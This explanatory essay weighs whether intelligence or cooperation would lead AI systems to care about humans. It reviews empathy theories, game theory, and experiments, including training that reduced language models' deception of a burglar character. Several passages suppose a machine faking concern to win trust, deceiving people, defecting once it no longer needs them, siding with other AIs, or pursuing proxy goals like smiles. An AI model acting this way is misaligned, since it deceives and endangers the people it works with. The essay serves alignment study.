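He starts from how he thinks mammals and birds learn. The brain builds a world model, a compressed internal description of what is happening, in which similar situations have similar codes. It also receives simple rewards and punishments, such as sweetness and pain. An animal can't try every situation its world model can describe, so its brain learns a reward model, which uses past experience to predict how good or bad a new situation would be. The animal needs these predictions to plan, because planning requires judging situations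 it has only imagined.

A good world model will probably represent pain in much the same way whoever is suffering. Separate, unrelated concepts for my pain and yours would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience to learn. The reward model has learned that states represented this way are bad, entirely from my own pain. When I see you in pain, it predicts something bad again, and I want your pain to stop. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy". The prediction is a mistake, since your pain doesn't hurt me, but it gives me a motive to help you even though all my rewards have been selfish.

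An invented example shows how this could work. Three features, each present (1) or absent (0), describe each situation: somebody is in pain, the situation is the agent's own, and both are true. The agent has experienced its own pain, which is worth −1 to it, and its own painless state, which is worth 0.

| Situation | Pain | Self | Pain-and-self | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own pain | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
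| Its own painless state | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Another's pain | 1 | 0 | 0 | not yet known |

The reward model gives each feature a weight and predicts the value of a situation by adding the weights of the features present. The painless state has only the self feature, so the weight on self must be 0. The weights on pain and on pain-and-self must then add up to −1, but the agent's experience doesn't determine how to divide this between them. Many learning methods favour small weights. The division with the smallest sum of squares is −0.5 each, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, whereas putting the whole −1 on either feature gives 1. Another's pain has only the pain feature, so the agent predicts −0.5 for it. The agent would therefore give up something to spare a stranger pain, but only half as much as it would to spare itself.

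This result depends on how the world model represents pain. If it had one feature for the agent's own pain and a separate one for everyone else's, the smallest-weight fit would give the second feature zero weight, and the agent would be indifferent to the pain of others. Millidge therefore expects empathy to come in degrees and to be strongest towards beings similar to the agent. He thinks this fits humans, who empathise more with their own group and with more closely related species.

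It is unclear whether a machine would represent our experiences as similar to its own. Millidge points out that it would learn from a huge amount of human writing, which might make the two representations more similar, but also that it might run in a data centre and have nothing like a human body. He suggests that larger models might have broader empathy, but allows that they might also draw finer distinctions, which is what would make the agent in the example indifferent.

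Even on this account, understanding people isn't enough to make a machine care about them. Millidge expects any sufficiently powerful world model to learn to represent other people's thoughts, because this helps it predict what they will do, but he says this ability is "not really related to empathy at all". AIXI, the idealised agent in Armstrong's argument, would understand people very well and feel nothing when it hurt them. Millidge's mechanism doesn't apply to AIXI, which can evaluate any state directly and so doesn't need to generalise from its own experience. Millidge is therefore arguing that empathy is likely in machines that learn their values as mammals do, a much weaker claim than that intelligence must bring empathy.

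### Whether the concern would last

The example no longer works if the agent also watches someone else in pain and nothing bad happens to the agent itself. The agent then learns that another's pain brings it a reward of 0, so the weight on pain has to be 0 and the weight on pain-and-self has to be −1. It now predicts its own rewards more accurately, but it no longer cares about anyone else.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that a learner would almost immediately stop confusing other people's experiences with its own (*Against empathy-by-default*, 2024). A child who loves tofu might feel warmly towards the first feta she sees because it looks like tofu, but after one bite she will judge feta by its own taste. Byrnes argues that eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are as easy to tell apart as tofu and feta, since only eating it makes you full. He accepts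 that thinking about your own happiness and thinking about a friend's will always use some of the same neurons, but he denies that this overlap would make you want your friend to be happy.

Adults still wince when they see someone punched in the stomach, so the theory has to explain why human empathy survives. In the comments below his post, Millidge replies that some of it doesn't, since people who see a lot of suffering often become hardened to it. He also suggests that the brain may pass the empathic signal to another region, which produces a real reward or punishment depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Another person's pain would then be a real punishment for the observer, and the reward model would have no mistake to correct. But this adds a special mechanism for social feelings, and the theory was attractive because it seemed to work without one.

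A machine might keep its empathy because it was a poor learner. Suppose its reward model has no feature for the combination of pain and self, and can only add a weight for pain to a weight for self. Once another's pain is known to be worth 0, the model cannot fit all three cases in the table. The fit with the smallest total squared error gives both weights −1/3. The agent still values a stranger's pain at −1/3, but it also values its own pain at only −2/3 and rates its own painless state as slightly bad. Its concern for others comes from mispredicting its own rewards. This counts against the emergence claim, because a more intelligent agent should make fewer such mistakes.

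A more accurate learner would keep its empathy if it never met evidence that other people's pain did it no harm. Human brains keep learning throughout life, but developers can train a machine and then fix its weights, which would preserve any mistake that training had not corrected. Fixing the weights seems an unreliable safeguard for a machine that learned by working with people, since it would meet many cases in which their pain did not affect it. The machine might also protect its concern on purpose. Bostrom's argument about keeping one's goals implies that an agent that already minded our pain would have a reason to keep minding it. But the agent would have to foresee the change, and Byrnes doubts that the concern would last five minutes.

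Alternatively, other people's pain may actually predict trouble for the agent. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that a young animal that depended on others might come to value their well-being in this way. Byrnes replied that driving was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, yet he started driving without hesitation as soon as he was old enough. A child who values her parents' health only because they feed her could likewise stop valuing it when she earns her own living.

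The outcome also depends on what the agent generalises. A commenter on Millidge's post pointed out that modelling someone who likes chocolate might lead an agent to want chocolate for itself, without wanting the other person to have any. If there was only one bar, they would then compete for it.

### Predicting people without feeling what they feel

In *Sympathetic Minds*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that humans use their own brains to predict one another. He thinks another person's brain is too complicated to work out from scratch, so we put our own into a similar state and see what it does. He calls this "empathy" and distinguishes it from "sympathy", which is hurting when someone else hurts. He argues that evolution favoured sympathy because it led our ancestors to help their relatives and allies, and that adding it was a short step because the machinery for mirroring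 others already existed.

Yudkowsky argues that a machine needn't work this way. A human brain cannot quickly rewire part of itself to resemble a stranger, but a computer can run a model of the stranger as a separate program, perhaps using different algorithms. Even a paperclip maximiser that needed human help would have no reason to mix this model up with its own state. It could learn when to smile to get people to cooperate, while regarding them as "machines with pressable buttons".

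In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky describes a machine that could switch programs in and out as needed. Today's large neural networks aren't neatly divided into separate programs, and training may favour shared parts where sharing is more efficient. Sutskever's point about efficiency is therefore more plausible for these networks than for Yudkowsky's machine.

But using the same parts to model itself and others wouldn't by itself make a system care about others. A language model learns to predict text by a vast number of people, and the most efficient way to do this may be to build one general model of people. It might then represent itself as just another character it can predict. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* suggests that humans similarly built their models of themselves from circuits that had evolved for modelling other apes. The essay adds that the circuits that read our own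 emotions also respond to our representations of other people's emotions. An AI could have the general model of people without this connection, and it would then understand other people's pain without minding it.

Mirror neurons don't show that understanding other minds leads to caring about them. If the same neuron fires when I raise a finger and when you raise one, it represents the raising of a finger. Millidge thinks any good world model would contain such neurons, just as it would recognise an object in different places. A goalkeeper may recognise a striker's movement because he has often made it himself, but he still wants to stop the shot. Byrnes considers many claims about mirror neurons "pretty sketchy".

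*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) reports mirror-like units in a small artificial network. One unit responded to another agent's distress through the same channels as to the network's own, and it contributed to helping. Nobody had programmed the distinction between self and other, so this supports the idea that a network can develop shared representations through training. But the result depended on the training conditions, and related units used the same inputs for self-preservation and for tactical help, so the shared inputs didn't determine what the network would do.

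### Sympathy as a built-in drive

If generalising from our own pain cannot explain lasting sympathy, innate drives might. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The cortex and several other areas learn during a person's life. Genes specify the design of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply innate drives such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. He thinks compassion, friendship and spite all depend on drives of this kind.

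Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, describes a circuit that he thinks produces some of these feelings. The circuit rewards me when a friend seems happy and punishes me when a friend seems to be suffering. This avoids the problem with Millidge's mechanism because the punishment is real, so my reward model is correct when it predicts that a friend's pain will be bad for me.

The circuit also has to respond to suffering that I cannot see. Byrnes gives the example of a large spider. If the brain punished a person only for seeing it, she would learn to close her eyes. He proposes that the brain learns to recognise related situations before it issues the reward or punishment, so that merely believing a spider is nearby is unpleasant. In the same way, I can feel bad about a friend who is suffering in another country.

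In this theory, whether I find someone's suffering unpleasant or pleasant depends on whether I see them as a friend or an enemy. In the discussion of Millidge's post, Byrnes imagines that Alice has stolen his kettle and burns her fingers on it. He would be pleased because it hurt her. He has to understand her pain to enjoy it, so understanding it better wouldn't make him kinder.

Even sympathy for a friend can lead to neglect. Since a friend's suffering feels bad to me, I can get relief by helping, but also by looking away or persuading myself that my friend is fine. Byrnes thinks people do both, and that they would look away more often if they didn't want to seem compassionate.

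Millidge cites a brain-scanning study that may fit his theory better. Israeli and Palestinian adolescents first showed an empathic response to people on both sides of the conflict, then suppressed it for the other side. This suggests that empathy starts out broad and people learn to restrict it. But an innate circuit that treats people as friends by default could produce the same pattern.

Byrnes's circuit is still a hypothesis, but even if he is wrong about its details, he could be right that an accurate learner would soon correct the mistake Millidge describes. If human sympathy needs an innate drive, a machine could have everything that makes humans intelligent and still lack sympathy. Byrnes hopes that understanding such drives will help developers make AI safe, which would mean deliberately building in concern for others.

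### Whether indifference is a kind of ignorance

The philosopher David Pearce, in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, thinks that a mind that doesn't feel what others feel lacks some knowledge. How much someone's toothache hurts is a fact about the world. On his view, a machine might record every nerve signal and predict every groan without understanding how the toothache feels. Pearce calls the human failure to grasp other people's points of view "an epistemic limitation", a gap in what we know, as well as a moral failing.

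A "full-spectrum" superintelligence would not have this gap. Pearce compares it to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone touch another person. He argues that you couldn't wantonly hurt others if you felt their pain as your own. He also thinks we measure intelligence badly. The abstract of his talk *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* (2011) calls IQ tests "mind-blind" because they ignore our ability to understand other minds.

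But I can know what a toothache feels like without having one now. If I have had one, I can remember it and recognise that yours is probably similar. A torturer may know very well what he is doing to his victim in the same way. Pearce could reply that a memory is a faint copy, and that fully understanding your pain means feeling it at full strength. In that case, a surgeon who suffered along with every patient would understand more than her colleagues but would probably be worse at operating. A superintelligence with other goals might have good reason to avoid that kind of understanding.

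A commenter, G Gordon Worley III, objects that Pearce assumes a superintelligence would model others with the same machinery it uses to model itself, as humans do. The reply to his comment concedes that an AI without consciousness could still take over the world, though it wouldn't count as full-spectrum because it couldn't understand every subjective point of view. Pearce also describes an unfeeling machine that might fill the world with bliss or torment without knowing what either was like. So even if he is right about full-spectrum minds, his argument doesn't apply to such a machine.

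A story that Sutskever told Patel may help Pearce less than it seems to. After brain damage, a man stopped feeling emotions. He could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Perhaps a capable agent needs something like emotions. Sutskever compares them to a value function, the part of a learning system that estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A machine might well need one, but it could use it to judge the progress of its own projects without considering how anyone else was doing.

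Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence might not preserve us even if it cared about us. He doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want humans to continue in their present form, and suggests it might turn a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel". Bostrom's utilitarian machine raised the same problem.

### Experiments with understanding and motivation

In simple simulations, researchers can give an agent information about another's needs without giving it a reason to meet them. Yoshida and Man (2025) did this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, using a game based on food-sharing experiments with monkeys. One agent had food, and its partner could not reach any. At each step, an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, where it stayed until it ate. The agent with the food could eat it or pass it to its partner. The game ended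 if either agent had low energy for ten steps in a row.

In Yoshida and Man's experiments, an agent rewarded only for maintaining its own energy rarely shared food with its partner, even when it could see the partner's energy level. When they made the partner's low energy count in the agent's reward, at half the weight of its own low energy, the agent shared often, even when it couldn't see the partner's energy level. When it could see that level, it shared more selectively, passing food when the partner's energy was low.

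In a harder version, the agent had to fetch the food, carry it along a row of five positions, and judge its partner's energy from an outward expression. It could learn how its own expressions reflected its own energy, then apply the same rule to its partner. Pairs survived an average of 295 to 368 steps when the agent had only information about its partner. They survived 2,147 steps when the partner's condition affected the agent's reward, and 2,812 with the best combination of information and shared reward. Even an agent that read expressions with an untrained, random rule kept the pair alive for 1,628 steps when its partner's estimated condition affected its reward.

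The basic result is unsurprising. Passing food never helped the agent's own energy, so always eating was the best selfish policy, as Yoshida and Man point out. The game also gave the agent its partner's energy as a separate input, which left little chance for the spontaneous generalisation that Millidge describes. But the result does show that seeing another's need doesn't lead a capable selfish learner to help when it has no reason to.

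A later experiment, reported in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), comes closer to Millidge's mechanism. Each agent learned a model of its own rewards and applied it to what it saw happening to others. In one game with five agents, at least three had to pull a lever at the same time to open a door. Each agent that pulled lost 1 point, and any agent at the door then gained 10. With three pulling and two at the door, the best possible total was 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Ordinary selfish learners never learned to pull the lever, even though they could see the whole game. Agents that also gave weight to the rewards they estimated for others reached 17 in two of the designs.

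The design also prevented the correction that Byrnes expects. Each agent trained its reward model only on its own experience, so the model never learned that another agent's success brought its own agent no reward. Each observation was centred on the agent it concerned, so the model evaluated another agent's situation as though it were its own agent's. Mohamed and colleagues also added a term that made the estimated rewards affect what the agent learned to do. An agent can therefore learn to cooperate by generalising from its own experience, but here people designed the system to use that generalisation and protected it from correction.

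The same knowledge could also make agents hostile. In another game, agents harvested apples and could fire a beam that deducted 50 points from the target. Mohamed and colleagues gave some agents a dislike of unequal results and exact information about the others' rewards. These agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average total fell to −1,935. An agent that dislikes being behind can use accurate information about its neighbours to decide whom to attack.

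An agent that judges others by its own rewards can also misjudge what they want. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in a game where two of five agents valued apples twice as much as the other three did. Judging by their own values still helped the agents share more evenly, but none of the methods gave more apples to those who valued them more. A machine whose rewards differed greatly from ours might make much worse mistakes, however much it wanted to help.

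In an earlier system, described in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), an agent imagines itself in another's position and estimates the other's reward. The designer sets a selfishness parameter that determines how much that estimate counts. At 1, the agent is an ordinary selfish learner, and near 0 it gives almost all the weight to its estimate of the other's reward. Its ability to imagine the other's position is the same at both settings.

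Some evidence suggests a similar gap in language models. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave several models standard psychological tests. The models did well at understanding thoughts and emotions but scored significantly below human participants on affective empathy. A model's answers may not reveal what, if anything, it feels, so the low scores don't prove that it feels nothing. But they give some reason not to infer affective empathy from success at cognitive empathy.

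### Training a model to represent others as it represents itself

Brain imaging suggests that how people treat one another is related to how much their neural responses to themselves and to others overlap. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) cites research on people who have performed extreme acts of altruism. In a brain region involved in empathy, their responses to their own distress and to other people's overlap more than usual. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap in their responses to pain and are more likely to deceive and manipulate.

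Psychopaths are the usual example of people who understand others without caring about them, but Millidge thinks they are not otherwise normal. They often have poor self-control, take extreme risks and learn poorly from punishment. He attributes both these problems and their lack of empathy to faulty reward models. If he is right, psychopathy doesn't show that a mind with normal reward learning can lack empathy. But it does suggest that people can still understand others when whatever makes them care is damaged.

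Carauleanu and colleagues tried to produce more overlap in AI models. They told a language model that it was in a house with a burglar called Bob and that both of them wanted to steal an expensive object. Bob then asked which room the object was in. If the model recommended the room with a cheap object, the researchers counted its answer as deceptive.

The researchers trained the models on pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one, the model had to suggest a room to itself, and in the other it had to suggest one to Bob. They measured how much the model's internal activity at one layer differed between the two sentences, then adjusted the model to reduce that difference. They repeated the training five times for each model and tested each result on 250 examples.

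| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When asked to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The reduction is large, and the training did little harm to the models' general abilities. On a standard conversation test, Mistral's score barely changed, and the other two models' scores fell by less than half a point from about 9. The starting rate of deception is less certain. The abstract of a workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that Mistral's deceptive answers fell from 95.2% to 15.9%.

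The effect didn't always carry over to new situations. In a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving altogether, but Mistral still deceived 99.7% of the time. In a story about escaping from a room, Mistral's deception rate fell only from 98.8% to 59.2%. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that all these tests used simplified situations.

It is also hard to know what the training changed. In Gemma, deception fell sharply, but one broad measure of the difference between self and other stayed at 0.527. The researchers then found that the difference in another set of components had fallen from 11 to 7.67. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises the method for relying mainly on intuition and says that it depends on correctly identifying how a model represents itself and others.

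Less deception doesn't necessarily mean more concern for others. In the main test, the honest answer helps a burglar find something valuable, so someone who cared about the owner might well lie. The model may only have learned to give the burglar the same answer it would give itself.

The experiment also doesn't show that overlap arises naturally, because the researchers trained the models to reduce the difference between self and other. Before this training, all three models answered every question correctly in a separate test of where Bob thought an object was, yet they deceived him in most or all of the burglar examples. This shows that they could understand what Bob believed and still mislead him. It doesn't show that they were naturally selfish, since the instructions told them to want the object.

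Carauleanu and colleagues also found a difference in overlap that they had not trained for directly. They built two versions of a simple agent that could identify which of two landmarks was the real goal, while a second agent could not. The first, honest version earned rewards only for reaching the goal. The other also earned a reward when the second agent was near the fake landmark, and it learned to lead that agent into a trap there. The honest version consistently had more overlap, and with at least 500 episodes per run, this measure distinguished the two versions every time. Both had the same design but different rewards, so the rewards probably explain the difference in overlap.

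## Whether the advantages of cooperation lead to concern for others

Someone who felt nothing for other people might still have selfish reasons to treat them well. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, and partners can often do what neither could do alone. Rafizadeh suggests that a very intelligent mind would notice this and find violence self-defeating. A longer version of the argument adds that lasting cooperation turns into concern, as it seems to have done in our species. These two steps need separate treatment because a machine might have no reason to cooperate with us, or might cooperate with us for centuries without caring about us.

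### When cooperation pays

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the first step. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or to defect, which means taking advantage of the other. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, call the four possible payoffs the temptation (T), the reward (R), the punishment (P) and the sucker's payoff (S). With commonly used numbers, a player receives:

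| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The player gets more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Two selfish players who meet once will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

Repetition can change this. Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another, and that both players use a strategy known as Grim: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a player who always cooperates expects R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects now gets T once and P in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

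R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the numbers in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. When the chance of another round is exactly 0.5, the game lasts two rounds on average, and a player can expect a total of 6 by cooperating (3 + 3) or by defecting (5 + 1).

P is what a player gets when both sides fight. If one side grows stronger and its P rises to 2, its threshold rises to about 0.67. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.6, so that the players expect 2.5 rounds. The stronger side still gets 7.5 by cooperating, but defecting now brings it 5 + 1.5 × 2 = 8, up from 6.5. If its P rises to 3, the threshold is 1, and no chance below certainty is enough. Permanent conflict is then as good for it as permanent cooperation, so the threat of conflict cannot deter it from defecting to gain an extra 2 in the first round. Cooperation needs both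 sides, so it can break down even if the weaker side is as willing as before.

A machine far stronger than its human partners would probably have a high P. R would fall as the machine learned to do our work for itself, and T would rise as it became able to seize more in a surprise attack. Both changes raise the threshold. If the machine could disable us in one attack, the calculation would no longer apply, because Grim deters a player only if its victim can retaliate.

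Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not assured. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and more than 157,000 choices. By their fifteenth repeated game, 53% of players cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round met the threshold, compared with 17% when it didn't. The theory predicts the direction of this difference, but nearly half the players defected even when they could have sustained cooperation.

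One reason is that a player doesn't know what the partner will do. If the partner is equally likely to play Grim or to defect every time, the threshold becomes (T − R + P − S)/(T − S). This threshold is 0.6 for the equal players in the table and 0.8 for the side whose P has risen to 2. Where this stricter condition held, 63% of experienced players cooperated.

Cooperation can also break down when the players know when it will end. If selfish players know which round will be the last, they will defect in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people in long games of known length don't behave like this until the final few rounds, which suggests that the theory assumes too much about what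 players know of each other's rationality. But defection near the end is still a problem. A machine that needed people to run its power stations for ten years, and expected to have robots for the job after that, might cooperate well for nine years and then defect.

People who doubt that a superintelligence would bargain with us sometimes say that we don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this is because we can't communicate with them, and that the usual explanation, that ants have nothing we need and we could take it if they did, is broadly wrong. Many householders would gladly leave sugar on the lawn if the ants would agree to stay out of the kitchen, but they have no way to make the offer. A superintelligence could make us offers, but it would still need a reason to prefer our work to that of other machines. Hauliers stopped keeping horses because lorries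 were cheaper, even though horses could pull as much as ever.

Avoiding a wasteful fight also does not guarantee decent terms. A shopkeeper who pays a protection racket and the gangster who collects the money have both avoided a fight. A machine that found violence inefficient could offer humanity a deal only slightly better than defeat, and humanity might be wise to accept it.

### How evolution turned cooperation into concern

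Plenty of cooperation in nature involves no concern for others. In some chains of bacteria, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. Sterile worker ants spend their lives tending larvae that aren't their own. Dan Hendrycks observes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that these creatures act from instinct, not love. The advantages of cooperation therefore can't by themselves explain why people care about those they help.

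Part of the explanation is kin selection. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry it too. Biologists write the condition as rb > c, where r is how closely the two animals are related, b is the number of offspring the relative gains and c is the number the helper loses. For full siblings r is ½, so the gene can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

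Animals also help others that aren't close relatives. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that have failed to feed that night. Such help can benefit the helper if the recipient is likely to return it, which biologists call direct reciprocity. It can also improve the helper's reputation, since others may be more willing to help an individual that has helped before.

Geography makes it easier for cooperation to evolve. A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment*, drawing on the work of the philosopher Brian Skyrms, points out that genes spread locally, so animals tend to meet others that behave as they do. In the extreme case, cooperators would meet only cooperators and get 3 each in the table above, while defectors would meet only defectors and get 1 each. Cooperators would then outcompete defectors even if no two animals ever met twice.

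These pressures favour helpful behaviour, and feelings are one way of producing it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how evolution equips animals with internal stand-ins for natural selection. An animal spits out a bitter berry because it dislikes the taste, without knowing that the berry might be poisonous, and its ancestors survived because they disliked the taste too. Concern for others plausibly began similarly. No early human could have worked out how many descendants she would gain by sitting up with a sick child or sharing meat with a neighbour, but someone who cared about the child and the neighbour would have got most of these decisions roughly right, quickly and without calculation.

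A person who cares in this way cares about the child, not about the number of her descendants. Her concern can therefore outlast the advantages that produced it. People love unrelated adopted children and send money to strangers who will never repay them. What was useful for reproduction became a final goal for people, so the second step of the argument did happen in our species.

### Why a better planner might not need to care

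Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that a machine would probably not develop kindness the way our ancestors did. Kindness presumably helped them form alliances and win trust, but adopting some of a partner's goals is only one way to do that. An agent could also build a record of honesty, let others inspect its reasoning, or merge with its allies completely. If it can work out when helping others will benefit it, it doesn't need a feeling that sometimes makes it help them for no benefit.

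A machine might nevertheless adopt some of its partners' goals. Soares replies that human kindness depends on many details, including how far we take on another person's aims, how long our patience lasts, which kinds of cheating we notice, and how we guard against people who exploit us. He expects a very different mind to settle these details in ways that we wouldn't recognise as kindness. We know something about how power corrupts people, but a machine might turn on its partners in circumstances that wouldn't affect a human, and nobody would have thought to guard against it.

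He also thinks that kindness might not survive reflection. A machine might be kind when it thinks about particular people but ruthless when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. If it noticed the conflict, it might decide that the game theory is right and replace its kindness with tools that serve the same purpose. Or it might notice that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. We would hope for it to extend its kindness to people it can't see, but it could resolve the inconsistency just as well by dropping the kindness altogether.

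This is a good case against the claim that cooperation must lead to concern, but a less convincing case that concern is unlikely. Soares calls his own examples implausible and uses them to illustrate the general point that small differences in how a mind develops can greatly change what it ends up wanting. One commenter on the essay asks for a direct argument that the outcome is so sensitive to these differences. Another objects that kindness appears often and reliably in nature, so "contingent" would be a better word than "unnatural". But the animals in which it appears share a history of helping relatives and meeting the same neighbours again and again, so they are weak evidence about a machine with a different history.

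### Whether trust requires real concern

The strongest reason to think that concern has advantages over calculation is that self-interested calculation can leave everyone worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Hume's story of two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other. "I have no kindness for you, and know you have as little for me," says one of them, so he expects no help in return for his own. They work alone and both lose their harvests. The farmer whose corn ripens first can promise to help tomorrow, but by then his own corn will be in and he will gain nothing by keeping his word. If he cared about his neighbour, and his neighbour could tell, they would both be better off.

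Soares rejects this view, but first sets out the evidence for it. People are quite good at spotting someone who wants to make deals with them but doesn't care about them, and those who don't care do less well as a result. Sociopaths exist, but they haven't taken over the population, and we might expect to see many more of them if faking concern for others worked as well as having it.

Machines may have another way to earn trust, which is to let others read their programs. The philosopher David Gauthier described agents whose intentions others can see, and argued that they should cooperate with anyone who would cooperate in return. Peter Danielson turned a version of this policy into a computer program that could read and run its opponent's program before it moved. It cooperated with copies of itself and defected against programs that always defected. Similarly, if the farmer in Hume's story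 could see in his neighbour's mind a fixed rule of returning favours, he could safely help him without either man having to like the other.

People can't read a large neural network as easily as Danielson's programs read each other, so we would have to judge a machine mainly by how it behaved. This may give the machine a reason to appear to care about us, but if it could predict exactly what would reassure us, it might find it easier to fake concern than to acquire it. Our ability to spot insincerity developed against cheats of about our own intelligence. Even if the machine did change its own goals to win our trust, a fixed commitment to keep its bargains would be enough. It would then be reliable while the bargain lasted, but would have no reason to be generous about anything the bargain left out.

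### Machines that depend on one another

A superintelligence might not be alone. If thousands of AI systems of similar strength had to work together, each would benefit from cooperating, because it would meet the others repeatedly, they could retaliate, and it would have a reputation to protect. Concern for others might develop among them for much the same reasons as it did among humans.

Hendrycks thinks that AI systems are quite likely to cooperate with each other and that this could make things worse for people. Humans cooperate with each other but seldom with ravens, because ravens have little to offer us, and he expects machines to treat us the same way once they are far more capable than we are. Kin selection would add to the problem, because two copies of one program are as closely related as anything can be, while a machine and a person are almost unrelated. It would therefore hardly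 ever favor a machine that made a sacrifice to help a person. Hendrycks reverses the inequality in Hamilton's rule, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. He adds that we are much more closely related to cows than to any computer, and that we wouldn't want machines to treat us as we treat cows.

Competition between groups has a similar effect. Chimpanzees are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards other troops. Groups made up only of machines would have an advantage over groups that included humans, unless the humans contributed something, so Hendrycks expects machines to side with one another.

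But human concern has spread well beyond the people who can repay it. Hendrycks describes the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle, in which people first cared about their families and tribes and later about other nations and races. Machines that truly cared about one another might extend their circle to us. Anyone who relies on this argument has to explain why the circle would grow. The advantages of cooperation can't be the whole explanation, because by then we would have little to offer them. Humans have depended on cows for thousands of years and still have only limited concern for them.

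### Shortcuts that harden into goals

Like humans, trained machines rely on shortcuts, which weakens Soares's contrast between human feelings and a machine's calculations. Training strengthens whatever produces good results, and a general readiness to help may be easier to learn than a precise rule about when helping pays off. Soares expects an AI to come to want some things for their own sake that were only useful during training, but he doubts they will be the same things humans came to want this way.

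One reply to *Niceness is unnatural* comes from a reviewer of most of the essays on shard theory, which studies how a mind's values form as it learns. The reviewer agrees that repeating evolution and hoping for kindness is doomed, but thinks that machine learning "always takes easy shortcuts", and that using the same machinery to model others as to model oneself may well be one of them. A machine that already valued other people's welfare, and approved of valuing it, would try to resolve its inner conflicts in ways that preserved this value. This is again Bostrom's argument about protecting one's goals. It answers Soares's worry about reflection only if the value takes hold before the machine starts to reflect, and the reviewer concedes that ensuring this is probably hard.

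Much also depends on which shortcut the machine learns. Heylighen retells Yudkowsky's example of a machine meant to make people happy. It learns that happy people smile, treats smiles as the measure of success, and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. A machine that learned to cooperate with people could similarly come to value their approval, their signatures on contracts or the absence of complaints. Each of these would accompany human welfare during training but might not later.

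If a shortcut did become real concern, the machine's intelligence would not have produced it. Shortcuts are most useful to a learner that can't yet calculate, so the concern would have to form early, in a training environment that happened to reward the right disposition.

### Whether intelligence and values can be separated

Heylighen rejects Soares and Bostrom's shared premise that intelligence and values are independent. He thinks this assumption is convenient for mathematics but "highly unrealistic", because intelligence and values evolved together in living things. Perception and learning developed to help animals survive, so what an animal notices depends on what it needs.

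Heylighen also argues that an agent without values could not act intelligently, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than a chessboard. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore nearly everything except what is relevant, and in his view it needs values to determine what that is.

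Heylighen may well be right that intelligence needs values of some kind. But a chess program copes with those 10<sup>88</sup> sequences by judging only which positions are likely to lead to a win, so it doesn't need to value its opponent's welfare. He would answer that chess is a closed world, and that an agent in the open world needs many values that hold one another in check. Even so, an agent could have many values, such as curiosity, caution, ambition and loyalty to its own copies, without having any concern for us.

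The evolutionary part of Heylighen's argument supports the emergence claim even less. Evolved values serve survival and reproduction, and he says that natural selection promotes selfishness. He uses this to explain wars, coups and the poisonings carried out by would-be Roman emperors, whose intelligence and values had evolved together like everyone else's.

It is also doubtful whether the evolutionary argument applies to machines. Heylighen himself stresses that AI systems didn't evolve to survive. They don't maintain their own bodies, and they would stop if the electricity failed. He concludes that they have "acquired preferences" rather than the inherent values that organisms have, and that we needn't fear they will want to dominate us. But if a machine has no evolved drives, we cannot infer its values from how intelligence and values developed together in animals.

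For large language models, Heylighen therefore relies on their training, since they learn values as well as knowledge from human writing, which mostly reflects conventional morality. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce something like "morally wrong". Heylighen says a model asked to plan a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, since nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

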